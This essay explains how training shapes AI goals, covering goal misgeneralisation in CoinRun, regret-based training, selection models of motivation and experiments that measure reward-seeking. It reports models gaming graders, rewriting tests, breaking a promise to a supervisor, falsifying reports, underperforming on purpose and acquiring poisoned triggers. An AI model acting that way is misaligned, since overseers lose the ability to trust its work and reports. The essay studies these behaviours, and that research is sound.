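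One difficulty is that nobody designed the network's internal parts individually. In 2024 Hurshman argued that these parts can't get functions from engineers' intentions, because the engineers have no beliefs about what the parts do. The abstract gives the counterexample of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. Forming the plates was therefore the minerals' function, because that was how they contributed to what the builders wanted. Likewise, if part of a chatbot helps it answer questions by keeping track of capitals, then keeping track of capitals is that part's function, whatever role it had in training.

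The abstract's main argument for this approach is that it fits what researchers want to know when they study a model's internals. They usually want to explain how the parts contribute to the work people now use the model for, and to predict where it will go wrong. A standard based on present use suits the first aim well, but it helps less with the second if training favoured something else. Suppose that reviewers liked flattery. A flattering falsehood is a failure by the standard of what the company intended, but we need the history of feedback to explain why the model produces such falsehoods and where to expect more of them.

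Because the definition includes users, it also gives one model many functions. A researcher might use the chatbot to find out what most people would write about Poland, and for that purpose "Warsaw" is the right answer even after the move. For a swindler who uses it to mislead people, a true answer would be a failure. So we have to say whose purpose we are judging by, as we had to choose between the mantis and the worm when judging the walk to water.

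Shea's definition is narrower because it also requires the system to produce the intended outcome robustly. A chatbot that named the right capital for only one wording of the question would not have the task of naming capitals, even if its designers intended it to. Naming capitals would still be its deployment function, so its wrong answers could still be counted as mistakes. If a model does name capitals reliably, under Shea's definition it can have both a task that its training stabilised and another that its designers intended. The same answer can succeed at one and fail at the other, so anyone judging the answer "Warsaw" should specify which task they mean.

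### Changing the arrangement inside the model

We can know what an answer is for without knowing how the model produces it. Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model relies on something that matches the world or on something that matches patterns of words.

We can describe the activity in one layer of a network as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Different prompts produce different points, and the arrangement of these points often mirrors an arrangement outside the model. For example, the points for colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" tend to be closer together when the colours are more similar. But such matches are easy to find and may be accidental. Even when a match is not accidental, the model may be using the statistics of colour words, which themselves reflect how the colours are related.

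For capitals, the two possible patterns are which city governs which country and which names occur together in writing. They overlap but differ. Williams suggests that writers may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, and Nigeria more often with Lagos than with Abuja. An experimenter could alter the arrangement in one layer to match the real capitals more closely, then separately alter it to match the word pattern more closely. If the model relies on the match with the real capitals, the first change should improve its performance more than the second, and weakening that match should do more damage than weakening the match with the word pattern.

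Training determines what counts as better performance. An experimenter should test whether changes make the continuations more probable if the model has had only pretraining, or make the answers more truthful if it has learned from suitable human feedback. The same change could therefore improve performance by one measure and harm it by the other.

Williams describes an experiment by Chen, Gan and colleagues, *More than Correlation* (2023), that goes part of the way. The researchers trained separate programs to estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the internal activity of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, when a prompt named the city. They used these programs to find which changes in the activity went with a change of position on the map. When the prompt mentioned Tokyo, for example, they could push the activity towards the pattern for Tokyo's true position or away from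 it. They then asked the model to complete a sentence saying which country the city is in.

Pushing the activity away from the true position made the answers much worse. Pushing it closer made them slightly better, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the models were already near the limit of what they could do. The small improvement is stronger evidence than its size suggests, because far fewer kinds of disturbance can correct an answer than can spoil one.

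Williams points out two shortcomings in the experiment. Neither model had learned from human feedback, so on Williams's account their task was to produce probable text, but Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true. Chen and colleagues also altered only the match with real geography. To show that the models rely on this match, they needed to compare it with alternatives, such as a match with which place names occur together.

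Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) come closer in one respect, because they intervened on the step from a country to its capital. They found that the models they studied got from "Poland" to "Warsaw" partly by adding a particular list of numbers to the activity in certain layers. Adding the same list while a model processed other prompts could turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Often it only moved the capital up the model's ranking of possible next words, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. This is some evidence that the models use a consistent relation between countries and cities, but the study did not test whether that relation follows the real capitals or the way people write about them.

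Separating the two may be harder than the example of Sydney suggests. Writers may often mention Australia and Sydney together, but they nearly always put "Canberra" after the words "the capital of Australia is". A model could rely on that narrower pattern of words, which matches the real capitals almost perfectly. The experimenter would then face the same problem as the biologist whose hares' legs and ears always matched. The experimenter can avoid this problem by using countries that have moved their capitals. Myanmar's government left Yangon for Naypyidaw in the 2000s, so a model trained only on older texts would have learned a pattern of words that no longer matches the real capital.

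## Predicting from its training what an agent will pursue

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that we can know exactly what training rewarded and still be wrong about what the trained system will do. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game whose character starts at the left of a level and has to get past pits and monsters. The only reward came from touching a coin, which was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin, the character often ran past it to the end of the level.

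An incompetent agent falls into the pits of an unfamiliar level, but the coin agent got past them and used its skill to reach the wrong place. Researchers call this second kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) recall a distinction Paul Christiano drew between such failures and ordinary incompetence.

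### Function and pursued goal

On the historical account, the purpose of running right was to get the coin. Training strengthened the tendency because it brought the character to the coin, and reaching the end of the level earned nothing extra. A character that reaches the end without the coin has therefore failed, as a mayfly fails when she lays her eggs on a road. In both cases the mechanism still works as it did before, but the surroundings have changed.

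Someone who used this function to predict the agent's next move would expect it to turn back for the coin. To predict what the agent will do, we need its *pursued goal*, the outcome that its present dispositions bring about across varied situations, whether or not its history favoured that outcome. We find it by varying the level. The agent jumps over a pit on the way to the end, but doesn't change course to get a coin placed elsewhere. So it pursues the end of the level, or perhaps just distance to the right, and we could only find out which by testing it on levels where the two differ. This behaviour doesn't imply that the network has a plan.

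The training history still explains why the coin agent runs to the right. But to predict that it would, we need to know what earned the reward, what else went along with the coin, and how easily the network could learn each of them.

### Two weights and one coin

We can see how this works in a model small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose the agent makes one choice in each level, left or right, and gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the coin. The weight *c* measures how strongly it goes towards the coin, and the weight *r* how strongly it goes right wherever the coin is. When the coin is on the right, both weights push the same way, and the chance of going right is

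σ(*c* + *r*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(6) is about 0.998.

Training changes each weight in proportion to its *gradient*, the rate at which the expected reward rises as that weight increases. Here both weights have the same gradient, σ(*c* + *r*) × (1 − σ(*c* + *r*)). If both start at 0, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two gradients stay equal, so the weights grow together, and training strengthens the tendency to go right as much as the tendency to go towards the coin. Lande and Arnold's calculation could not divide the credit between the two traits in hares whose legs and ears always matched, but training here divides the credit equally between the two weights.

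Now suppose that the coin is on the left in 2% of levels. In those levels the two weights push in opposite directions, and the chance of reaching the coin is σ(*c* − *r*). The expected reward is

*J* = 0.98 σ(*c* + *r*) + 0.02 σ(*c* − *r*)

If earlier training has brought both weights to 3, the gradients are

- for *c*: (0.98 × 0.00247) + (0.02 × 0.25) ≈ +0.0074
- for *r*: (0.98 × 0.00247) − (0.02 × 0.25) ≈ −0.0026

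Training now strengthens the tendency to go towards the coin and weakens the tendency to go right. The levels with the coin on the left make up only 2% of the total, but they have about twice the effect of all the others combined. The agent already succeeds more than 99% of the time on the ordinary levels, so it has almost nothing left to learn from them, whereas it succeeds only half the time when the coin is on the left.

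The correction is slow, even if the unusual levels are there from the start. The sum *c* + *r* determines success in ordinary levels, and the difference *c* − *r* determines success in unusual ones. Both follow the same curve, but the difference takes 49 times as long (0.98 / 0.02). When the agent gets the coin in 99% of ordinary levels, it gets it in only about 63% of unusual ones. Its overall score is 98%, and a developer looking only at that score might well stop training.

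With equal weights, the agent would be equally likely to go left or right whenever *c* and *r* disagreed. The real agent went right more often than that, probably because a network can learn to go right more easily than it can learn to recognise a coin. We can model this by making the coin's signal half as strong, so that the chance of going right in ordinary levels is σ(0.5*c* + *r*). This also halves the gradient for *c*. If we train the agent with the coin always on the right until 0.5*c* + *r* reaches 6, the coin contributes 1.2 and the tendency to go right 4.8. When we then move the coin to the left, the agent goes right with probability σ(4.8 − 1.2), or about 0.97.

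Adding 2% of levels with the coin on the left no longer weakens the tendency to go right, at least at first. The gradient for *r* is now about +0.0019, so the tendency keeps growing. This agent hardly ever goes left, so it hardly ever gets the reward that would correct it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about language models, that training can only reward or penalise the behaviours and motivations that the system tries out.

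### Searching for the levels that matter

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. These agents missed the coin less often in later tests, even when only a small share of the levels had a randomly placed coin. But this remedy works only if someone thinks of moving the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a form of training that searches for the right levels automatically.

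Their example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which usually lies in the top left corner. A *distinguishing* level is one in which a mouse could be perfect at reaching the corner and still do badly at getting the cheese. They first prove a result about ordinary training, which uses a fixed mix of levels. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share afterwards. Let *C* be an amount of reward that a corner-seeking mouse can lose in any of these levels, on a scale where the total reward runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that training stops at some *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, then at least one policy

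1. is good enough for training to stop at,
2. is perfect at going to the corner, and
3. falls short of the best possible reward after training by more than β*C*.

For example, if α is 0.02, ε is 0.03, β is 0.9 and *C* is 0.8, the mouse could look almost perfect in training and then lose more than 0.72 of a possible 1. The theorem doesn't imply that training will produce this policy. The coin example suggests that this depends on what the network learns most easily, which the theorem leaves out.

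The alternative relies on *regret*, which is the best reward any policy could get in a level minus the reward the agent gets there. One program trains the agent to have low regret, while another keeps changing the mix of levels to make the agent's regret as high as possible. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the second program can raise the mouse's regret by moving the cheese out of the corner, so the mouse then has to train on the levels it gets wrong.

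Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if this training comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's reward will be within ε of the best possible on any other mix of the same levels. When the mouse can see the whole maze, this follows because some policy is best in every level, which makes the lowest possible worst-case regret zero. An agent within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on the worst mix, and so on every mix.

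It matters that the second program looks for high regret and not just low reward. A program that looked for low reward could wall off the cheese, and the mouse would learn nothing from a maze in which every policy fails. The researchers show that training on mazes chosen for low reward can still produce goal misgeneralisation.

In experiments with small simulated grids, agents trained on a fixed mix of levels pursued the wrong goal. Regret-based training made this less common but did not eliminate it, and more advanced versions of the method did better. The programs that search for levels are imperfect, and the method's guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the levels they find fall short of the worst case.

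The method can be used without knowing in advance what the wrong goal might be, but the second program must be able to produce distinguishing levels. This is easy with cheese in a simulated maze and much harder with events that will happen only after a system is in use. The reward must also be right in those levels. If the designers never imagined cheese outside the corner and rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that went there would have zero regret, and the search would find nothing to correct.

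### Agents with two goals in their past

The coin agent had one kind of training, but many AI systems go through several kinds in turn, and each may have a lasting effect. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents that learned to find objects in small mazes. Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid containing a goal with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 for every other move, and a run lasted at most 200 steps. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, then retrained eight copies of each agent, every copy on a different red or black goal. This gave 108 agents, including the originals.

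An agent that trains only on red crosses never has to choose between red objects and crosses. To separate the two, Brown and Young put their agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. They tested 276 pairs, 100 times each. Some of the objects were green or had one of two shapes that no training goal had.

Nothing in this training required the agents to choose consistently between two objects, so they might have behaved erratically. To test this, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as σ(score of A − score of B). They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the object with the higher score was the one the agent chose more often. This figure measures how consistent the agents were, not how well their training predicts their choices, because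 the scores came from each agent's own choices in other mazes.

The preferences depended on training, though not only on the latest goal. Shape generally mattered more than colour, with crosses having the strongest effect and black the weakest. After the second stage of training, agents still favoured features of their first goal, even when their second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for it, and the agent learned less about whatever was new. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. A rat that has learned that a light signals a shock will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

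The lasting preferences show another difference between predicting a behaviour and saying what it is for. If the second goal is a black ring, the agent meets no crosses during the second stage, so nothing rewards or penalises its preference for them, and the preference lasts. On Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory, the preference may no longer be for anything, like the eyes of a naked mole rat, but it still affects where the agent goes. To predict what an agent will pursue, we may therefore need to know about its earlier training, even if we can work out what its behaviour is for now from recent training alone.

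### Simulating the training

Brown and Young also developed a method, called *latent policy gradients*, for predicting an agent's preferences from a description of its training. The method replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

1. Describe each object by a list **φ** with one entry for each of the ten colours and shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and zeros elsewhere.
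2. Let **w** be a list of ten hidden numbers, and give each object the value *v* = **φ** · *S***w**. The table *S* describes how easily the network learns about each feature, and how far learning about one feature affects another.
3. Take σ(*v*) as the chance that the agent reaches a goal with value *v* when no other object is present.
4. Simulate a stage of training by changing **w** in 100 small steps, each of which increases *J* = σ(*v*) + τ*h*. Here *h* is the *entropy* of the outcome, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to reach the goal or miss it, and τ determines how much this counts.
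5. Start the next stage with the **w** that the previous stage produced.
6. Predict the agent's choice between two objects with values *v*₁ and *v*₂ by making the chances of reaching the first object, the second and neither proportional to e^*v*₁, e^*v*₂ and 1.
7. Compare the predictions with what real agents did, and adjust *S*, τ and the starting value of **w** to reduce the error.

The gradient in the fourth step is

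(1 − τ*v*) × σ(*v*) × (1 − σ(*v*)) × *S*ᵀ**φ**

The middle of this expression is the gradient from the coin example. The factor 1 − τ*v* slows learning as *v* grows and stops it when *v* reaches 1/τ. Each stage of training therefore raises the value of its goal to about 1/τ and divides the increase among the goal's features.

For simplicity, suppose the network learns about all features equally easily, learning about one doesn't affect the others, all values start at 0, and 1/τ is 2. An agent that trains on red crosses ends up with a value of 1 for red and 1 for crosses. If it then trains on red rings, a red ring already has a value of 1 because it is red. Training adds the remaining 1, split equally between red and rings.

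| Training, in order | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| red ring | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| red cross, then red ring | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings should prefer a black cross to a black ring, even though its latest rewards all came from rings. The same rule implies that early goals persist, shared features grow stronger and new features are blocked.

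The real features were not equally easy to learn. We can calculate from Brown and Young's fitted values, ignoring a small negative starting value, that when a new agent trains on black crosses, about 87% of the value it learns goes to the shape and 13% to the colour. When it trains on red crosses, about a third goes to the colour.

The researchers fitted one set of 57 numbers to 298 agents, including some that had trained with worthless "distractor" objects in the maze. The method predicted the agents' choices more accurately than a version that used only the last stage of training, or a version in which learning about one feature never affected another. When the researchers fitted the numbers to agents with one stage of training, the method also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, which suggests that order has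 only a modest effect overall, or that the method doesn't yet capture that effect properly.

Brown and Young tested one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. They also assume that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. They knew which features to list because they had drawn the objects themselves. This is a more serious limit on using the method elsewhere, since we have no complete list of features for a language model. Even in CoinRun, someone who didn't think of "rightward" as a feature could not have used the method to predict that the agent would run past the coin.

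### Different motivations, same reward

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more general way to think about the problem in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Their model is about *cognitive patterns*, which are computations within an AI that influence its actions (definition quoted in Betley 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). For example, a robot might have a cognitive pattern that makes it grab whatever its vision system classifies as rubbish near the centre of its view. A pattern has a lot of influence if the AI would act very differently without it.

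In this model, a motivation is a description of an AI's behaviour that helps us predict its decisions. A tendency to close every bracket in a piece of code would count, so a motivation need not be a long-term goal.

According to Mallen and Shlegeris, two things determine which patterns end up with influence. Selection favours a pattern to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes its own selection. Some patterns are also more likely than others to begin with, and the model calls this difference an *implicit prior*. They compare the combination to the way in which evidence changes the probability of a hypothesis. In a simple version,

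final odds = prior odds × relative success under selection

Suppose a network is four times as likely to develop a tendency to run right as a tendency to seek coins. If both tendencies earn the same reward throughout training, their relative success is 1, so the odds are still four to one at the end. More training of the same kind would not change those odds. In the mazes, how easily a network learned about crosses acted as a prior.

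The same thing can happen when a language model learns to write code and is rewarded when its code passes tests. The model may aim to solve the user's problem, to pass the tests, to get a high reward, or to have training preserve its present tendencies. Good code usually passes the tests, passing the tests brings the reward, and the reward strengthens whatever produced the code. As long as each step leads to the next, a model with any of these aims will write the same code and get the same reward. There was a similar chain in the earlier question of whether the frog's snap was for catching flies, for food or for survival. But a frog can't aim at having descendants, whereas a capable language model has read about how developers train language models and might aim at any step.

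If the tests have faults, a model that aims to pass them can get more reward than one that aims to help the user, because it can exploit faults that the other would not. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that do as well as possible under selection, and does not present reward as an especially likely target within this family. It also says that training is far from certain to produce any of these motivations.

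One reason for doubt is a technique called *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is allowed. A model that aims to follow instructions will then exploit them too, and so earn about as much reward as one that aims only at reward. Training is therefore less likely to replace the first aim with the second. The developers permit a behaviour they want to avoid so that it doesn't separate models with good motivations from models with bad ones.

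A motivation can also gain an advantage by improving faster than competing motivations. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) summarises a framework in which rewarding a behaviour makes the system more skilful at it and reinforces the motivation behind it, at the expense of other motivations in the same context. Both effects carry over to other tasks, depending on how similar they are. A comment on *Physics of RL*, the post that set out this framework, points out that a model which reasons explicitly about reward may do badly at first but be more likely to discover effective strategies. If so, we could not predict which motivation will win from the rewards each one earns at the start.

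The behavioural selection model helps organise such arguments, but it doesn't supply the priors, which decide the outcome when rewards are equal. It also barely addresses systems that can reflect on their own motivations and change how they act on them. This omission will matter more as systems become more capable.

### Measuring which traits spread

Researchers have begun to replace these qualitative arguments with measurements. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses ideas from population genetics to predict how reinforcement learning will change a language model that has already learned to imitate example answers. The predictions are based on two measurements taken before the first update, which are how common a behaviour already is and its *selective advantage*, meaning how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives.

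In this kind of training, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, software scores them, and the update makes responses that score above the group's average more likely. A behaviour therefore spreads if responses that contain it tend to score better than the others. But the updates can act on a behaviour only where it occurs, so a very rare one may hardly spread, however well it would score. The coin agent that almost never went left had the same problem.

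The Beam team used a single run to estimate how fast their training changes a model. With that estimate, they predicted how much each part of the reward would increase in 318 runs. The correlation between the predicted and actual increases was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. These predictions were better than those based only on whether the model could already earn the reward in at least one of several attempts. The team also used the same estimate to predict whether a given misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions.

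This is good evidence that we can predict how common a behaviour will become during training, but predicting what the model will pursue outside training is harder. If two motivations lead to the same behaviour in every training task, the behaviour is equally common and equally advantageous under both, so we can't tell from these measurements which motivation is spreading.

*Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, is meant to identify the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces it as a way to measure these pressures, so that researchers can test claims about them. The team, which also included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it against several kinds of reinforcement learning. If developers knew which pressure was making a bad trait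 more common, they could change that part of the training.

Elementary calculus shows why it is useful to separate the pressures. If *T* is the rate of some trait and *J* is the expected reward, a small training step of size η changes the trait's rate by approximately

η × (∇*T* · ∇*J*)

We calculate the part in brackets by multiplying each weight's effect on the trait by its effect on the reward, then adding up the results. The expected reward is a sum over different kinds of level, so we can work out separately how much each kind contributes to the change.

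In the coin agent with the weak coin signal, the trait of running right when the coin is on the left never earns a reward. Training on the 2% of levels where the coin is on the left pushes the trait down by about 17 millionths per unit of step size, but training on the ordinary levels pushes it up by about 47 millionths, because it strengthens the general tendency to go right. The trait therefore becomes more common, much as the hares' ears grew longer because of selection for long legs. If we looked only at the levels in which the agent ran the wrong way, we would conclude that training was getting rid of the trait.

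Training on many different tasks may also favour strategies that work across all of them, such as seeking reward, an idea that *Physics of RL* formalises. Suppose that 1,000 updates are split evenly across the training environments. With ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100 updates, and with 100 environments it gets ten. A strategy that works everywhere gets all 1,000 in both cases. This assumes that an update in one environment also strengthens the strategy in the others. If a model instead learns to seek reward separately in each environment, greater variety gives that strategy no such advantage.

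This is compatible with the advice to move the coin around, because variety affects different proxies differently. Moving the coin creates levels in which running right goes unrewarded, which helps to separate the coin from the right end of the level. But when the proxy is reward itself, no new level can separate it from reward. If the grader makes a mistake, a model that seeks reward will follow the grader, and training will reward it for doing so. Adding more environments corrects this only if their graders are accurate enough that seeking reward brings no extra benefit, and even then the model that seeks reward does just as well as the one that does the task.

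## Testing whether a language model serves the task or the grader

Two language models can write the same working program for different reasons. One may write it because it solves the user's problem, and the other because it will get a high score from the *grader*, which is whatever assigns reward in training. Where the grader rewards good work, both models get the same reward, so we can't tell them apart by their reward in training.

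Outside training, serving the task and serving the grader can visibly conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the user asks for a random odd number, and a stray-looking block of data beside the request describes a grader that rewards even numbers. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking because the model acted on what it believed the grader rewards.

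In that case the model's written reasoning showed what it was doing, but we can't rely on this. On tests meant to bring out such behaviour, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of their transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Some transcripts must therefore include such actions without mentioning a grader.

Telling the model in the prompt what the grader likes doesn't work well either, because a capable model may notice that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 noticed, and wrote its code the way users were said to prefer. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, but someone who saw only its code would have counted it as a choice against the grader.

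### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), changes what a model believes about its grader before the test begins. A model "believes" something here if it answers questions and acts as though it were true. The procedure for one pair of preferences is as follows.

1. Choose two ways of writing code that work equally well, such as building a list with a for-loop or with a *comprehension*, a compact one-line form in the Python language.
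2. Have a language model write thousands of articles, memos and textbook pages from an imaginary world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions. Have it write as many in which OpenAI's leadership wants for-loops.
3. Train one copy of the model to predict the text of all these documents.
4. Exchange the two preferences and train a second copy on the new documents.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and subtract the second copy's rate of comprehensions from the first copy's.

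The gap will be positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the leadership, and close to zero if it ignores both. The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership prefer. They leave out how any model behaves, because a copy might imitate a model it had read about.

The test includes a rival preference because an earlier version failed without one. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law favours comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns only that the grader likes comprehensions may write them because it infers that users like them too.

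The design resembles Adams and Dickinson's test of rats that had come to dislike their food, but here the researchers change what the model believes about reward and then test it without giving any. The rate at which the model writes comprehensions should change if it writes them to please the grader, but not if it writes them merely from habit.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python problems, the gaps favoured the party each version was trained to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader was set against users. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers note that the original model already leaned that way, and that the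 training to please users had worked least well. That may explain the result, but the result is still a reason to trust the size of a single gap less than the difference between the gaps of two versions of a model that read the same documents.

### Keeping a promise when the grader wants it kept

The researchers applied the test to four *checkpoints*, saved copies of o3 from different points in a single reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against the users, the leadership or European law. When the documents set two of these rivals against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little across checkpoints. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing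 documents. The increase in siding with the grader was clear on short Python problems and less certain on some other tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and the leadership demands honesty. The other set swaps these demands. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise, in about 300 attempts per condition.

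| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap is 16 percentage points for the early checkpoint and 78 for the late one. Changes near 0% or 100% can look small in percentage points, so for coding style the researchers compared *log-odds*, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rate. On that scale the gaps here are about 0.7 and 4.2, so the conclusion is the same.

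The late checkpoint did not learn to break promises from the documents, since it broke them about 87% of the time before reading any. The 9% result is more informative because in that condition the model had read that its developers wanted the task finished, and it still kept its promise. If it had been pursuing either completion or its developers' wishes, it should have used the tool.

The early checkpoint's figures are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents brought its rate well below the starting level. The researchers suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late in training.

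### Was there selection for pleasing the grader?

Testing one checkpoint shows the model's present dispositions. Comparing checkpoints adds some history by showing that the preference for the grader grew while the model was learning from rewards. In Sober's terms, this is good evidence of selection *of* reward-seeking but weaker evidence of selection *for* it, since the preference could have grown along with something else that earned reward, such as the model's better understanding of its own situation.

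Comparing models with and without a particular kind of training gives more direct evidence of the cause. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks that rewarded code for passing tests, and both learned to rewrite the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the originals the same documents about graders. On short Python problems, the average gap in the grader's favour, measured by comprehensions, was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already noticed that Kimi K2.5 took to cheating less readily.

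The documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the cheating models had learned something broader than that one trick. But the original models had none of this extra training, with either good or faulty tests. To find out what the faulty tests contributed, we would need to train a third version on the same tasks with tests it couldn't rewrite.

According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 describes an internal pattern that represents the grader. When Anthropic's researchers pushed the model's activity away from this pattern, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is like disabling a gene and finding that the animals have fewer young. If the pattern was helping the model earn reward, training would tend to preserve it because of that effect. However, disturbing a network can also lower its reward by making it worse at the task,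 so the result is stronger evidence if other disturbances of the same size lower reward less.

None of these tests can show why a model wants to please its grader. It may seek approval for its own sake, or to protect some other aim from being trained away. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from Apollo Research, acknowledges that the results fit both explanations but says the first is more likely for current models. It proposes changing the model's beliefs about the grader's power rather than about the grader's tastes. A model that seeks approval only to protect another aim should stop trying to please a grader that it believes can no longer affect that aim.

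Training on invented documents can also have unintended effects. To see whether Kimi K2.5 would deliberately do badly on a benchmark, the Apollo researchers taught it that developers would remove some of its knowledge if it scored too well. It did badly at times, but its reasoning showed that it sometimes thought developers had already removed the knowledge and that it could no longer do well.

### No such effect in Olmo 3

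*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment during an AI safety course. The attempt used Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the effect.

Højmark and colleagues followed o3 through a run of reinforcement learning at one of the largest AI companies, whereas vigji used Olmo 3, an open research model that probably had much less of this training. vigji also trained *adapters*, small sets of additional weights, while the o3 study changed all the weights. Adapters can't fully explain the different results, because Højmark and colleagues used them on gpt-oss-120b and found large gaps.

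Reinforcement learning does seem to affect how Olmo 3 models respond to tests. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often the models remark that someone may be testing them. The remarks became more common when the models learned from example answers, much rarer when they learned from comparisons between answers, and more common again during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate. This is compatible with vigji's result, because a model can notice a test without trying to please whoever set it.

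Before vigji's attempt, Højmark and colleagues had warned that a failure to find the effect would be hard to interpret. They revised their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. A model could often say what the grader liked when asked, but not recall it while writing code. vigji's result could therefore mean that Olmo 3 has no preference for its grader, or that the documents did not affect its work. The result is still a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker. The evidence that reward-seeking rises during training still comes from a single run of one model.

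### Permission to cheat

What a model learns from a reward can depend on the instructions it had at the time. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models rewarded for cheating on programming tasks may also misbehave in quite different settings. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

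Inoculation prompts, which permit the cheating during training, are meant to prevent this. When developers later leave the prompt out, the model misbehaves less in other settings than one trained without it. One explanation is that cheating on request is less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

A list of actions and rewards would look the same whether or not the model had permission to cheat, but cheating also counts as obedience only if it had permission. On the historical account, we therefore need to know what the model had been told, as well as what it did, to work out what the reward stabilised.

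*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (Riché and nielsrolf, 2026) suggests that part of the effect may be unrelated to permission. If any unusual instruction is present in training and absent afterwards, the model may tie the bad behaviour to that instruction and behave better without it. The paper examines this in seven set-ups from earlier papers, using irrelevant instructions for comparison. If an irrelevant instruction works as well as permission to cheat, the model has learned when to misbehave, and its motives may be no better.

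Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, describe a case where this seems to happen. They trained a small open model on examples of cheating, each with an instruction saying that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. The model then gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before. When they mixed such examples with ordinary ones that lacked the instruction, so that only 20% involved cheating, the rate rose to 16% when the instruction was present but did not change under an ordinary instruction.

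Their explanation again involves two properties that always occur together. In the cheating examples, these are the instruction and a certain kind of task, and the model mostly connects the bad behaviour with the task. The ordinary examples include similar tasks without the bad behaviour, so the model connects the behaviour with the instruction instead. The instruction can then trigger misbehaviour on other subjects.

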